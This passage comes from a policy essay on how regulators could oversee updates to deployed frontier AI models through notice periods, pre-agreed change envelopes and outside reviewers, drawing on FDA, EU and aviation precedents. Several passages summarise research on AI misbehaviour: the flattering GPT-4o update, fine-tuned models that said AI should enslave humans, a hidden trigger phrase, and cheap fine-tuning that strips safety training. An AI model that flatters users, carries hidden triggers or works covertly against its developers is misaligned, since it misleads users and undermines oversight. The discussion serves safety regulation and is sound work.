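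Two parts of the tree would need to change before a regulator used it for updates to deployed models. The first question should compare the updated model with its reference version, because an update can undermine the old assessment without making the model riskier than everything else the developer sells. The guide also treats a single new tool or a revised system prompt as a minor change that does not bring a system into scope by itself. That is sensible for adding a calculator or changing the prompt's tone, but not for adding command-line access or removing the prompt's safety instructions.

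The developer would still answer all three questions itself, including whether a change had "significantly" or only "partially" invalidated the safety case. The guide asks developers to present the strongest counterarguments to their own conclusions and to explain any evidence they leave out, which would help a regulator challenge a doubtful answer. But if the developer decided that the safety case still held, the regulator would not learn why until the quarterly report.

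### Could AI developers live with a waiting period?

Thirty days would be a long wait for a product that changes every few weeks. A shorter period, such as ten working days for a moderate update, would be more realistic. It would delay each release by two weeks but would not necessarily reduce the number of releases, since the developer could work on the next update in the meantime. OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o came out about ten weeks apart on average, so a two-week delay would have been noticeable but not prohibitive. A developer could also send the notice before finishing its internal tests, as long as the notice period restarted if it changed the update.

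Whether even a short wait is worthwhile depends on how good the regulator is at spotting errors. Let *u* be the chance that an update is both harmful and misclassified, *d* the chance that the regulator notices in time, *H* the harm if it ships and *W* the cost of waiting. The wait benefits society if

u × d × H > W

Suppose, again with invented figures, that *H* is $1 billion, *W* is $300,000 and *d* is 20%. The wait is then worthwhile if *u* is above 0.15%. If overworked staff spot only 2% of such errors, *u* must be above 1.5%. If nobody reads the notices, the wait costs money and achieves nothing. The calculation leaves out the possibility that developers might be more careful because someone might read their reasons.

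The number of notices therefore matters. If 15 developers each made 40 updates a year and sent a notice for every one, the regulator would receive 600, or more than two per working day. If they listed minor updates in a quarterly report and each sent advance notice of about ten others, it would receive 150, or about three a week. A small team could probably read that many within ten working days, though it could not repeat the developers' tests on all of them. Developers would also need a reason not to bury important notices among trivial ones, which is another argument for a separate quarterly list.

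If silence counts as consent, a backlog at the regulator does not block updates. The regulator replies only when it has doubts, and all other updates go ahead on a known date. But neither the developer nor the public can tell whether the regulator agreed with a notice or never read it. The nuclear regulator eventually stopped reviewing the summary reports that operators still had to send. To help prevent this, an AI regulator could record who read each notice and publish the share that staff read in time. Schultz could not give that figure for the FDA. The regulator should have to explicitly approve the riskiest updates, as the FDA does for major changes.

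Developers would also worry that a notice might reveal their plans to competitors or their weaknesses to attackers. These concerns justify limiting what is published, but not withholding the notice from the regulator. Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies redact their public summaries where necessary and put details of their defences against malicious employees in a confidential annex. They add that confidentiality alone should not stop developers from giving important safety information to a regulator with the authority to see it.

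Confidentiality also has drawbacks. Robert Hauser, one of Oukrop's doctors, said that publishing the February 2005 figures might have saved his patient's life. The FDA at first refused to release Guidant's annual reports to The New York Times because they contained trade secrets, then reversed itself on appeal and released much of the data. Schultz argued that deciding what to publish from hundreds of filings a year would take too many resources. An AI regulator could avoid some of that work by requiring developers to submit a public version with each notice, which the regulator would release when the update ships. Commercial secrecy is much less important by then, though some security details would have to stay confidential.

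The most serious objection is that waiting could delay a safety fix, such as OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o. The drug rule addresses this by letting manufacturers make some protective changes, such as strengthening a warning on a label, as soon as the FDA receives notice. They can also request a faster review, on public health grounds, of changes that need prior approval. An emergency exception for AI could similarly let a developer immediately return to an earlier assessed version, tighten a filter or disable a tool, if it notified the regulator at the same time and the regulator could review the change afterwards.

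The exception should not cover everything a developer calls a safety fix. New weights that repair one fault can introduce others, so they should normally go through a faster review instead. The developer should also state in the emergency notice who still uses the faulty version. Guidant's redesign protected only patients who received the new device, and a developer could repeat the mistake if it corrected its own chatbot but left the old model running in other companies' products.

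## Can the permitted changes be agreed in advance?

Advance notice requires a regulator to look at each update as it arrives. With a change envelope, the regulator does most of that work at the start, when it approves the permitted changes and their tests. The FDA already approves these envelopes for medical devices that use AI, because manufacturers often want to retrain the software after it goes on sale.

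### The FDA's plans for medical AI

A December 2022 law (21 U.S.C. § 360e-4) lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The manufacturer may then make the changes in the plan without the new application they would normally need. The device must be safe and effective without any of the changes, so a manufacturer can't get a faulty product approved by promising to fix it later.

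The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. The agency issued a new edition on 18 August 2025, according to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, and the FDA's 2025 edition keeps the same three parts:

1. **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes and gives a reason for each. It states how often it expects to make them, whether software will apply them automatically, and whether every device will receive the same change.
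2. **Modification protocol.** For each change, the manufacturer sets out how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and release the update. It fixes the passing scores beforehand and keeps the test data away from the people who train the model.
3. **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they do in combination.

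In the 2024 edition, the FDA lists three kinds of change that may suit a plan. A manufacturer can improve performance by retraining on new data from the same type of patient. It can adapt the software to new inputs, such as images from another make of scanner. It can also extend the device's authorised use to a subgroup of the original patients, once it has enough data on them. A plan can't change the device's intended use, and the FDA thinks most changes to the medical conditions or patients a device is meant for would be too hard to judge in advance.

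In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer plans to retrain software that monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The retraining is meant to reduce false alarms, but the new version must still detect nearly as many real emergencies as the original, within a margin fixed in the plan. The FDA leaves the figures blank, but suppose the original detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is 2 points. A version that detects 89% in tests would pass if the manufacturer could show statistically that the true figure was no lower than 88%. Because each version is compared with the original, five updates that each lost a point could not bring the figure down to 85%.

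The law has another protection against this kind of drift. Many manufacturers get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For that comparison, they may use only the version that the FDA cleared or approved, not one changed under a plan. A changed version becomes eligible once the FDA has cleared it in a later application. An AI regulator could adopt the same rule, so that an update shipped under an envelope could not become the reference version until it had been reassessed.

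### When a change falls outside the plan

The manufacturer itself decides whether a change fits the plan. If it does, the manufacturer records the change and its analysis in its own quality system and goes ahead. This is still self-classification, but the plan narrows the decision. There is much less room for argument over whether the software detected at least 88% of emergencies on the agreed test than over whether a change is significant.

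A manufacturer whose change fails the test should record the failure and drop the change. It may test again if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. If the manufacturer departs from the agreed method, it will probably need a new application. The ordinary rules apply to a change outside the plan, so the manufacturer decides whether that change needs FDA approval. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

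In the intensive-care example, the manufacturer retrains the software and finds that it can now predict instability before it begins. The software still detects instability at least as well as before, with no more false alarms. The manufacturer wants to advertise the new ability, but the plan included no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer has to apply again. So an improvement can take a device outside its plan, just as a fault can.

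The FDA's guidance doesn't state how many devices have plans, only that most of the applications with plans that the agency has reviewed were for machine-learning devices. It recommends that each device's public summary describe the planned changes and tests, and that the labelling describe the changes already made. Outsiders could in principle count the planned and completed changes, but they still wouldn't learn how often manufacturers wrongly decide that a change fits the plan. The agency also drafted guidance for medical devices in general, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), which it marked "not for implementation".

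### Two versions for drugs

The drug rule, 21 CFR 314.70, offers manufacturers a similar arrangement called a comparability protocol. The manufacturer describes a future production change, the tests it will run and the results that would show the drug was unaffected. If the FDA approves the protocol, the manufacturer may be able to use a less demanding reporting procedure for the change, such as giving 30 days' notice instead of seeking prior approval. The FDA still learns of the change, whereas it may not when a device manufacturer follows its plan. An AI regulator could combine the two approaches by letting a developer ship an update within the agreed limits immediately but requiring a copy of the log entry the same day.

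The Q12 guideline takes the opposite approach. It was adopted in 2019 by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and industry groups agree common standards. Under Q12, the manufacturer and the regulator agree on the "established conditions", the details of a drug and its production that are necessary to assure quality. The manufacturer must tell the regulator if it changes any of these, but it can manage changes to other details within its own quality system.

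For an AI model, the established conditions would be the facts the safety case depends on, such as a filter, the absence of command-line access or a ceiling on inference compute. Listing them would be useful, but letting developers freely change everything else would be risky. Drug manufacturers have long experience of which production details matter, whereas an AI developer may invent a training method that nobody thought to list. An envelope should therefore list permitted changes as well as forbidden ones, and any unlisted change should go to the regulator.

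Neither arrangement requires regulators to publish how many manufacturers use it or how often an agreed change goes wrong. Both are useful as designs, but they offer little evidence of how well envelopes of pre-agreed changes catch errors.

### Europe's predetermined changes

The EU's AI Act allows providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to plan some changes in advance. These rules are separate from the Code of Practice for the most advanced models. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on sale, and another after any "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), which Pacchiardi and colleagues quote, a change is substantial only if it was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes are not substantial modifications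 under Article 43(4) if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation.

This can be a weaker check than the FDA's. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including recruitment, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. It can therefore define the permitted changes without outside approval, although market surveillance authorities can investigate later.

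CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) expects predetermined changes to count under the provision only if they stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. CERRE is a research centre on regulation whose corporate members include Apple and Microsoft, both of which supported or contributed to the series that includes this paper. The paper also points out that providers have a strategic choice, because a broader first assessment leaves fewer updates that need a new one. Similarly, the FDA says that more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of changes.

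Even an update that fits its plan can cause problems in other systems. CERRE imagines a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery. A second system uses the rating to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The provider of the first system retrains it on data from more recent patients, as its plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for the elderly. But a "high-risk" rating now means something slightly different, so the alarm system may perform worse even though it hasn't changed. Many companies build products on frontier models, and an update could affect those products in the same way. An envelope can require the developer to warn these customers and keep the old version available for a while, but it can't ensure that every product is tested.

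CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider periodically reassessing whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial one, though it would weigh this against the extra burden. It also warns that general-purpose systems fit the scheme badly because they usually have no initial conformity assessment to serve as a baseline. But a frontier developer that has signed the Code has a Model Report, which already describes the techniques the developer plans to use over the next six months. That description could become an envelope of permitted changes if tests and limits were added and the AI Office approved it.

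There is no record yet of how the European version performs. The high-risk rules will not apply until late 2027 or 2028.

### A sample envelope for a frontier model

The following envelope borrows from all these schemes. Its figures are invented, and a regulator would have to set real ones from evidence.

| Term | What the developer and regulator agree |
|---|---|
| Reference version | The last fully assessed version, with its safeguards, tools and inference settings |
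| Permitted changes | Post-training for style, accuracy, new languages and routine coding; edits to the system prompt that keep its safety instructions; stricter filters |
| Excluded changes | New tools; more inference compute than the last assessment covered; looser safeguards; new kinds of reward signal; anything unlisted |
| Compute cap | All post-training since the reference version may use at most 1% of the compute that went into training it |
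| Required tests | Dangerous-capability tests on a version without the usual refusals; open-ended conversations that test for flattery, deception and hostility; some questions that only the regulator holds |
| Score limits | A virology score below 45%, after allowing for error (the reference version scores 40%); no success at a cyberattack task that the reference version failed; flattery in at most 5% of test conversations |
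| Rollback | The developer keeps the previous version ready and returns to it within 24 hours if an agreed warning sign appears |
| Expiry | After six months, or at once if there is a serious incident or evidence that the tests miss a risk |

The GPT-4o case is the reason for excluding new reward signals. The compute cap is cumulative, so a developer can't avoid it by splitting a large change into small ones.

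The virology limit needs a rule for measurement error. Let *s* be the updated model's score as a fraction, *n* the number of questions and *L* the limit. The update passes if

s + 1.645 × √(s(1 − s)/n) ≤ L

The added term is a margin for error that gives about 95% confidence that the true score is below the limit. An imprecise test therefore makes the limit harder for the developer to meet, whereas a developer applying the European Code's "similarly safe or safer" criterion can interpret the margin of error in its own favour.

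Suppose the developer trains the model to give shorter and more accurate answers. This permitted change uses 0.2% of the reference version's training compute, which brings the total so far to 0.5%. The updated model answers 410 of 1,000 virology questions correctly. Adding the margin of 2.6 points gives 43.6%, which is the figure compared with the limit. The model fails every cyberattack task that the reference version failed, and it flatters the user in 3% of test conversations. The developer ships the update that day and sends the regulator the log entry. The developer has a good reason to use a large test, because with only 200 questions, the same 41% score would have had a margin of 5.7 points, which would have put the update over the limit.

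A month later, the developer trains the model to finish longer coding jobs. Routine coding is also on the permitted list, and total compute rises to only 0.8%. The virology and flattery scores barely move, but the model now completes an attack on a simulated network that the reference version could not. This takes the update outside the envelope, so the developer has to drop it, retrain the model or begin a reassessment, without any need to debate whether the new ability is "material". The case resembles the FDA's example of intensive-care software that learned to predict instability, but that example involved a claim the manufacturer wanted to make, whereas an attacker can use a frontier model's new ability whether or not the developer advertises it.

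The developer must not be able to retest until it gets a lucky result. If an update's true virology score is exactly 45%, it has about a 5% chance of passing one test of 1,000 questions. If the developer can try ten times with fresh questions and report the best result, that chance rises to about 40%. If it reuses the same questions, it gradually learns what the test contains. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this. An AI developer should record every attempt and retest only when it can show that something went wrong with the test itself.

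Strict limits also produce false alarms. An update whose true score is still 40% would fail the 1,000-question test about 6% of the time. If the envelope had ten such separate tests, a harmless update would fail at least one about 45% of the time. With 4,000 questions in each test, these failures would almost disappear. So larger tests are the best protection against both kinds of error, if the developer and the regulator can write enough good questions.

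### Can anyone predict what fine-tuning will do?

The compute cap and the list of permitted changes are based on the assumption that a small amount of ordinary training has small effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone can guarantee this. In principle, a developer could calculate before release how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour, and show that the model would stay compliant anywhere within that range. But Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can do this and are sceptical that one will appear soon. They explain that with deep learning there is generally no way to guarantee the effects of new training data before seeing the data.

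Experiments provide some support for this doubt. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which a user asked for help and received code with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model about subjects unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. In some it said that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave dangerous advice to a bored user. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

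Two comparison models did not become misaligned. One was trained on secure code, and the other on the same insecure code, except that the user in each example had asked for it to teach a class on security. The two insecure-code datasets differed only in the apparent reason for writing the code, and a permitted category such as "routine coding" would have included both. A list of permitted changes therefore can't by itself keep out training that has broad effects.

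Very little training can be enough to make a model less safe. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced similar effects in a model with only half a billion parameters. They also did so in a larger model by adding a single tiny component and training only that. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, costing less than $0.20, was enough to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened the safety training, though less. A compute cap of 1% would not have stopped any of these changes.

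These results show what can happen but don't measure how often it does. The emergent misalignment researchers chose bad training data on purpose, and a careful developer would filter out much of it. The effect was also weaker in some models. An open model from Alibaba gave misaligned answers to the selected questions only about 5% of the time. But the flattering version of GPT-4o came from routine post-training meant to improve the product.

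### Limiting the results instead

A developer can stay within an envelope without predicting a change's effects, by making the change, measuring the result and shipping the update only if the scores are within the limits. Under the FDA's plans, too, a manufacturer that retrains its software must then show that it meets the agreed standard. Pacchiardi and colleagues also propose testing the altered model directly as one way to judge how much its behaviour has changed. Their doubt about prediction is therefore a strong objection to an envelope with only a compute cap, but a much weaker one to an envelope with score limits. A cap is still useful because the developer must return to the regulator after a certain amount of training, even if no test has detected a problem.

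The reply is only as good as the tests. The intensive-care software has one task, and its manufacturer can count how many emergencies it detects. People use a frontier model for almost anything, so the tests can cover only a small part of what it might do. An envelope that relied only on OpenAI's own tests would have permitted the flattering GPT-4o update.

The experiment with insecure code suggests that open-ended tests can reveal a broad fault that nobody predicted. If 20% of a model's answers are misaligned, a sample of 20 answers has about a 99% chance of including at least one misaligned answer. If the rate is 6%, the chance is about 71%, and a sample of 100 answers would raise it above 99%. Samples of this size take little effort to collect, but the test works only if someone asks suitable questions and recognises a bad answer.

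Faults that appear only in certain circumstances are much harder to find. Betley and colleagues trained another version of GPT-4o to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular phrase. About half of its answers to the selected questions were misaligned when the phrase was present, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 when it was absent. At a rate of one in 1,000, a test of 1,000 answers would have only a 63% chance of including a misaligned one. The researchers planted that phrase deliberately, but the ordinary insecure-code model also gave more misaligned answers when a question asked for a reply in a code-like format. A developer that tested only normal conversation could therefore underestimate the problem in a coding tool.

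Score limits are more convincing for dangerous abilities than for general behaviour, because a regulator can list the attacks that worry it most but not every way a model might mislead someone. The first envelopes should therefore be narrow. Stricter filters and small style changes are reasonable candidates, although even these need open-ended tests. The regulator could add routine coding later if updates of that kind kept passing both the envelope's tests and the next full assessment. If the regulator refused an envelope, the developer could still ship updates by the ordinary route, just as the FDA can approve a device after the manufacturer withdraws an unsatisfactory plan.

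An envelope also has to cost less than the reassessments it replaces. Much of the saving comes from skipping the studies with biologists and other specialists as long as the automated scores stay within the limits. This is safe only if the scores track what the specialists would find. A developer could check this by occasionally picking at random an update that passed the automated tests and giving it the full assessment. If the specialists found a danger that the automated tests had missed, the regulator should suspend the envelope and review every update shipped under it.

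## Can an outside reviewer be trusted to confirm the classification?

Even with a change envelope, the developer still judges whether an update fits inside it. A third-party reviewer could confirm that judgement before release or make it instead of the developer. But a reviewer is only useful if it is willing to disagree with the developer, and that depends a good deal on who can dismiss it.

Regulators have used three kinds of reviewer. Under delegation, some of the firm's own employees act for the regulator. The regulator can withdraw their authority, but the firm sets their pay and can fire them. A hired reviewer is a separate body that the firm chooses and pays. The regulator may be able to cancel its accreditation, and the firm can hire someone else next time. An assigned reviewer gets its work and money from a regulator, a public fund or another outside source, so the firm under review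 can't dismiss it, though its funder can.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that each new airliner design meets its safety standards. This takes a vast number of judgements about drawings, test results and safety analyses, and the agency lets manufacturers' employees make many of them. Under its Organization Designation Authorization scheme, the FAA authorises a company to run a unit of engineers and inspectors who make these judgements on the agency's behalf. The manufacturer proposes how it will show that the aircraft complies, and the FAA decides which judgements to make itself and which to delegate. An FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw Boeing's unit of about 1,500.

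Delegation gives the regulator reviewers who know the design and can work at the manufacturer's pace, but it also tends to grow. According to the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX 8, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

The 737 MAX was an update to an airliner that the FAA had first certified in the 1960s. Its larger engines changed how it handled when the nose was high, so Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The first version of MCAS acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when sensors showed both a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and a high g-force. It could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time.

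In 2016, after flight tests showed handling problems at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight. It dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the previous limit. A single faulty angle-of-attack sensor could now trigger the software repeatedly in ordinary flight. That happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

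### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The Inspector General found that the FAA's flight-test personnel knew about the 2016 change, but that key certification engineers and the staff responsible for pilot training said they did not. The training staff had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived them about when the software could operate. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud, however.

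In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated Boeing employees who were authorised to act for the FAA. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and more pilot training. They proposed describing it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and one of the authorised employees agreed. An AI developer could do the same by presenting a new capability as an improvement to an old one.

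The committee also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, compared with the four seconds or less assumed in guidelines. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. Several of the authorised employees knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA. It blamed the crashes on Boeing's faulty technical assumptions and lack of openness, and on "grossly insufficient" FAA oversight.

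Fear may explain some of this silence. In a November 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded perceived possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own experts in Boeing's favour on other safety questions, including the protection of the MAX's rudder cables.

An international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, put more weight on how Boeing and the FAA divided the work. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concluded that Boeing's certification documents never evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function. It also found that the FAA didn't know enough about the software, and wasn't involved enough, to assess Boeing's plans for it independently. The panel criticised the rules for changed aircraft for concentrating on the altered parts,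 and recommended assessing how a change affected the whole aircraft.

A reviewer who is afraid of the AI developer may stay silent about a dangerous update, and even one who isn't afraid can miss it if the developer supplies the evidence in pieces. The reviewer would need to compare the complete updated system, including its tools and safeguards, with the reference version. The developer would also need to tell the reviewer about any change made after the review began.

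### Did the 2020 reforms work?

Congress tightened the rules on delegation in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each person a large-aircraft manufacturer selects for its unit. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about their designs, and supervisors may not interfere with unit members' work. The Act also stops the FAA from delegating findings on critical design features until it has checked the underlying assumptions about how pilots will respond.

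The expert panel that the Act set up to review these units reported in February 2024. Boeing had reorganised its unit in a way that reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. Although the law banned interference, the panel found that managers could still use their ordinary power over staff to retaliate, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide who is furloughed first.

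In September 2025 the FAA proposed to fine Boeing about $3.1 million for safety violations, mostly in manufacturing. It alleged that an employee outside the unit had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX that the member had found noncompliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The reforms had evidently not ended the pressure, but the unit member had judged the aircraft correctly and the FAA learned of the incident. Neither finding gives an error rate, so it is unclear how much more accurate delegated decisions have become.

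A few employees at an AI developer who have a legal duty to the regulator could be a useful source of information, because they would know about an update weeks before anyone outside the company. They would be a poor choice to make the final decision on how to classify it, because the developer would still employ them.

### Reviewers that manufacturers hire

In 1997 Congress set up an FDA programme in which private organisations review some applications for low- and moderate-risk medical devices. The manufacturer chooses an accredited organisation and pays it a negotiated fee. The organisation reviews the evidence that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and sends the FDA a recommendation. The FDA then has 30 days to decide. It can reject the recommendation and can also withdraw an organisation's accreditation.

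The private reviewer therefore advises and the regulator decides, which limits the damage a reviewer can do by deferring to the manufacturer. It also saves less work, because the regulator may repeat the review. FDA staff repeated so much of the reviewers' work that the agency committed, in its 2017 fee agreement with the industry, to ending routine re-review. These reviewers have handled only a small share of device applications, partly because the programme excludes many riskier devices. Manufacturers also have little reason to pay a private reviewer if the FDA is likely to do the review again.

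An AI regulator would face the same trade-off between saving staff time and checking reviewers' work. If it repeated 60 of every 100 third-party reviews, it would spare its staff only 40, while developers paid for all 100. If it repeated none, it would not know which reviewers were careless. Repeating a random tenth, plus any that looked doubtful, would take much less staff time than routine re-review. The regulator could then publish how often it disagreed with each reviewer.

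The best evidence on how payment affects reviewers comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative on a random selection of plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool, rechecked some of their readings and later rewarded accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit, and their plants polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. Classifying a model update also takes more judgement than measuring smokestack emissions,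 which makes it easier for a reviewer to skew the result.

### Audits under state law

Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an auditor with demonstrated competence, including experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the following year.

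The audit covers the part of the Act that deals with updates. As in California, the developer writes its own criterion for a substantial modification into its framework and must follow that framework. An auditor could therefore ask for records of individual updates and check whether the developer applied that criterion. The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, though it may require the auditor to review them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

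But the Act doesn't require the auditor to examine any particular classification, or to judge whether the developer's criterion is sensible. The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied", in the words of the law firm Cooley (2026). An auditor could confirm that a classification procedure exists, look at a few examples and stop there. If the procedure counts only new weights as a modification, the auditor could find perfect compliance even though the developer had added tools and loosened safeguards without any new report.

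An auditor who finds a material deviation describes it in a report, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The auditor can't delay an update or order a reassessment. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

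California, by contrast, has begun by regulating the reviewers. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces a law that gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a system for designating "independent verification organizations". Developers don't have to use one. A designated organisation may charge the developer market rates, but the fee can't depend on its findings and the developer may not control its conclusions. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation for reasons such as conflicts of interest and misleading audit reports.

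This would give the state some power over a reviewer that is too accommodating to developers, as the FDA has over its accredited organisations. The law does not require anyone to review an update, but a developer might commission a review anyway. If someone later sues over harm from a model, the law treats an audit under a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence. A designated organisation must report to the state each year on its own methods, funding and governance, but not on the developers' decisions.

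From 2029, a companion law requires anyone who carries out certain AI audits in California to register. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state will run a public registry, take reports of misconduct and have the power to remove auditors. An earlier version of the law barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, but the final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a frontier developer soon after auditing it therefore has a reason to be agreeable during the audit.

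### Public evaluators in New York and Australia

New York's new evaluation centre is closer to an assigned reviewer. The centre, at Binghamton University, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT, the state office that implements the RAISE Act, review developers' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers. It has $55 million in donations and capital. If none of that money comes from the developers it evaluates, they will have little power over it. Reviewing a framework would let the centre criticise a vague definition of a substantial modification before a developer relied on it. But the centre would need access to internal records to see how the developer classified a particular update.

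Australia may go further. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that it would legislate to make frontier AI companies allow independent evaluation of their models, and would propose a new regulator to enforce the rules. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there is no draft law yet, and that the government has not decided what the evaluation will involve or how to protect commercially sensitive information. The drafters could still require companies to show evaluators the change log. Without that requirement, a company might satisfy the law by offering each new flagship model for testing and classifying everything else itself.

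### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers are now letting outsiders work inside the company. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access".

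According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR's six-person team has company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's publications. It can ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need the company's permission to publish.

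With this much access, METR could probably find out how Anthropic classified an update and why. Its task is to assess the company's risks, incidents and practices, which could easily include classification, but Anthropic has not announced that METR must confirm each decision. If METR disagreed with one, it could publish its objection, but Anthropic could still release the update. Anthropic also entered the arrangement voluntarily and could presumably end it.

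OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect them. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests for post-training.

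Transluce's work is the most relevant to routine updates. Similar work before the GPT-4o update might have exposed the lack of a flattery test. But none of the four evaluators is assigned to check classifications. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is more general. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed this voluntary agreement in September 2026 and promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator on whether their "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. CNA reported that the companies agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December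 2026 and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

A broad reading of "controls" would include the procedure for classifying updates, but the Accord doesn't mention such a procedure. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord also has no common auditor or testing method. One company's auditor might therefore examine classifications while another's checks only that the monitoring software is running. The auditor does at least report to the board committee, so it can raise problems without going through the managers who want to release the update.

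| Scheme | Who chooses the reviewer | Does the reviewer see update classifications? | What it can do if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits | The developer | It can ask for them, but need not check any particular one | Report a deviation |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Usually the developer | Only if the audit happens to cover them | Depends on the audit |
| New York's centre | The state | It helps review frameworks; no announced role in single updates | Advise the state office |
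| Australia's plan | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Probably, though it has no announced duty to confirm them | Publish its objection |
| OpenAI's four evaluators | OpenAI | Only where an assignment touches on them | Report within its assignment |
| The Accord's auditors | Each company | Only if the company counts classification as a control | Report to a board committee |

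### How well would these reviewers do the job?

None of the schemes whose terms are settled fully removes the developer's influence. Consider a firm that depends on a developer's fees. Let *q* be the chance that an unwelcome objection loses it the contract, *V* the value of the future work, *e* the chance that a wrong confirmation becomes public, and *L* what the firm would then lose. It has a financial reason to confirm a doubtful classification when

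q × V > e × L

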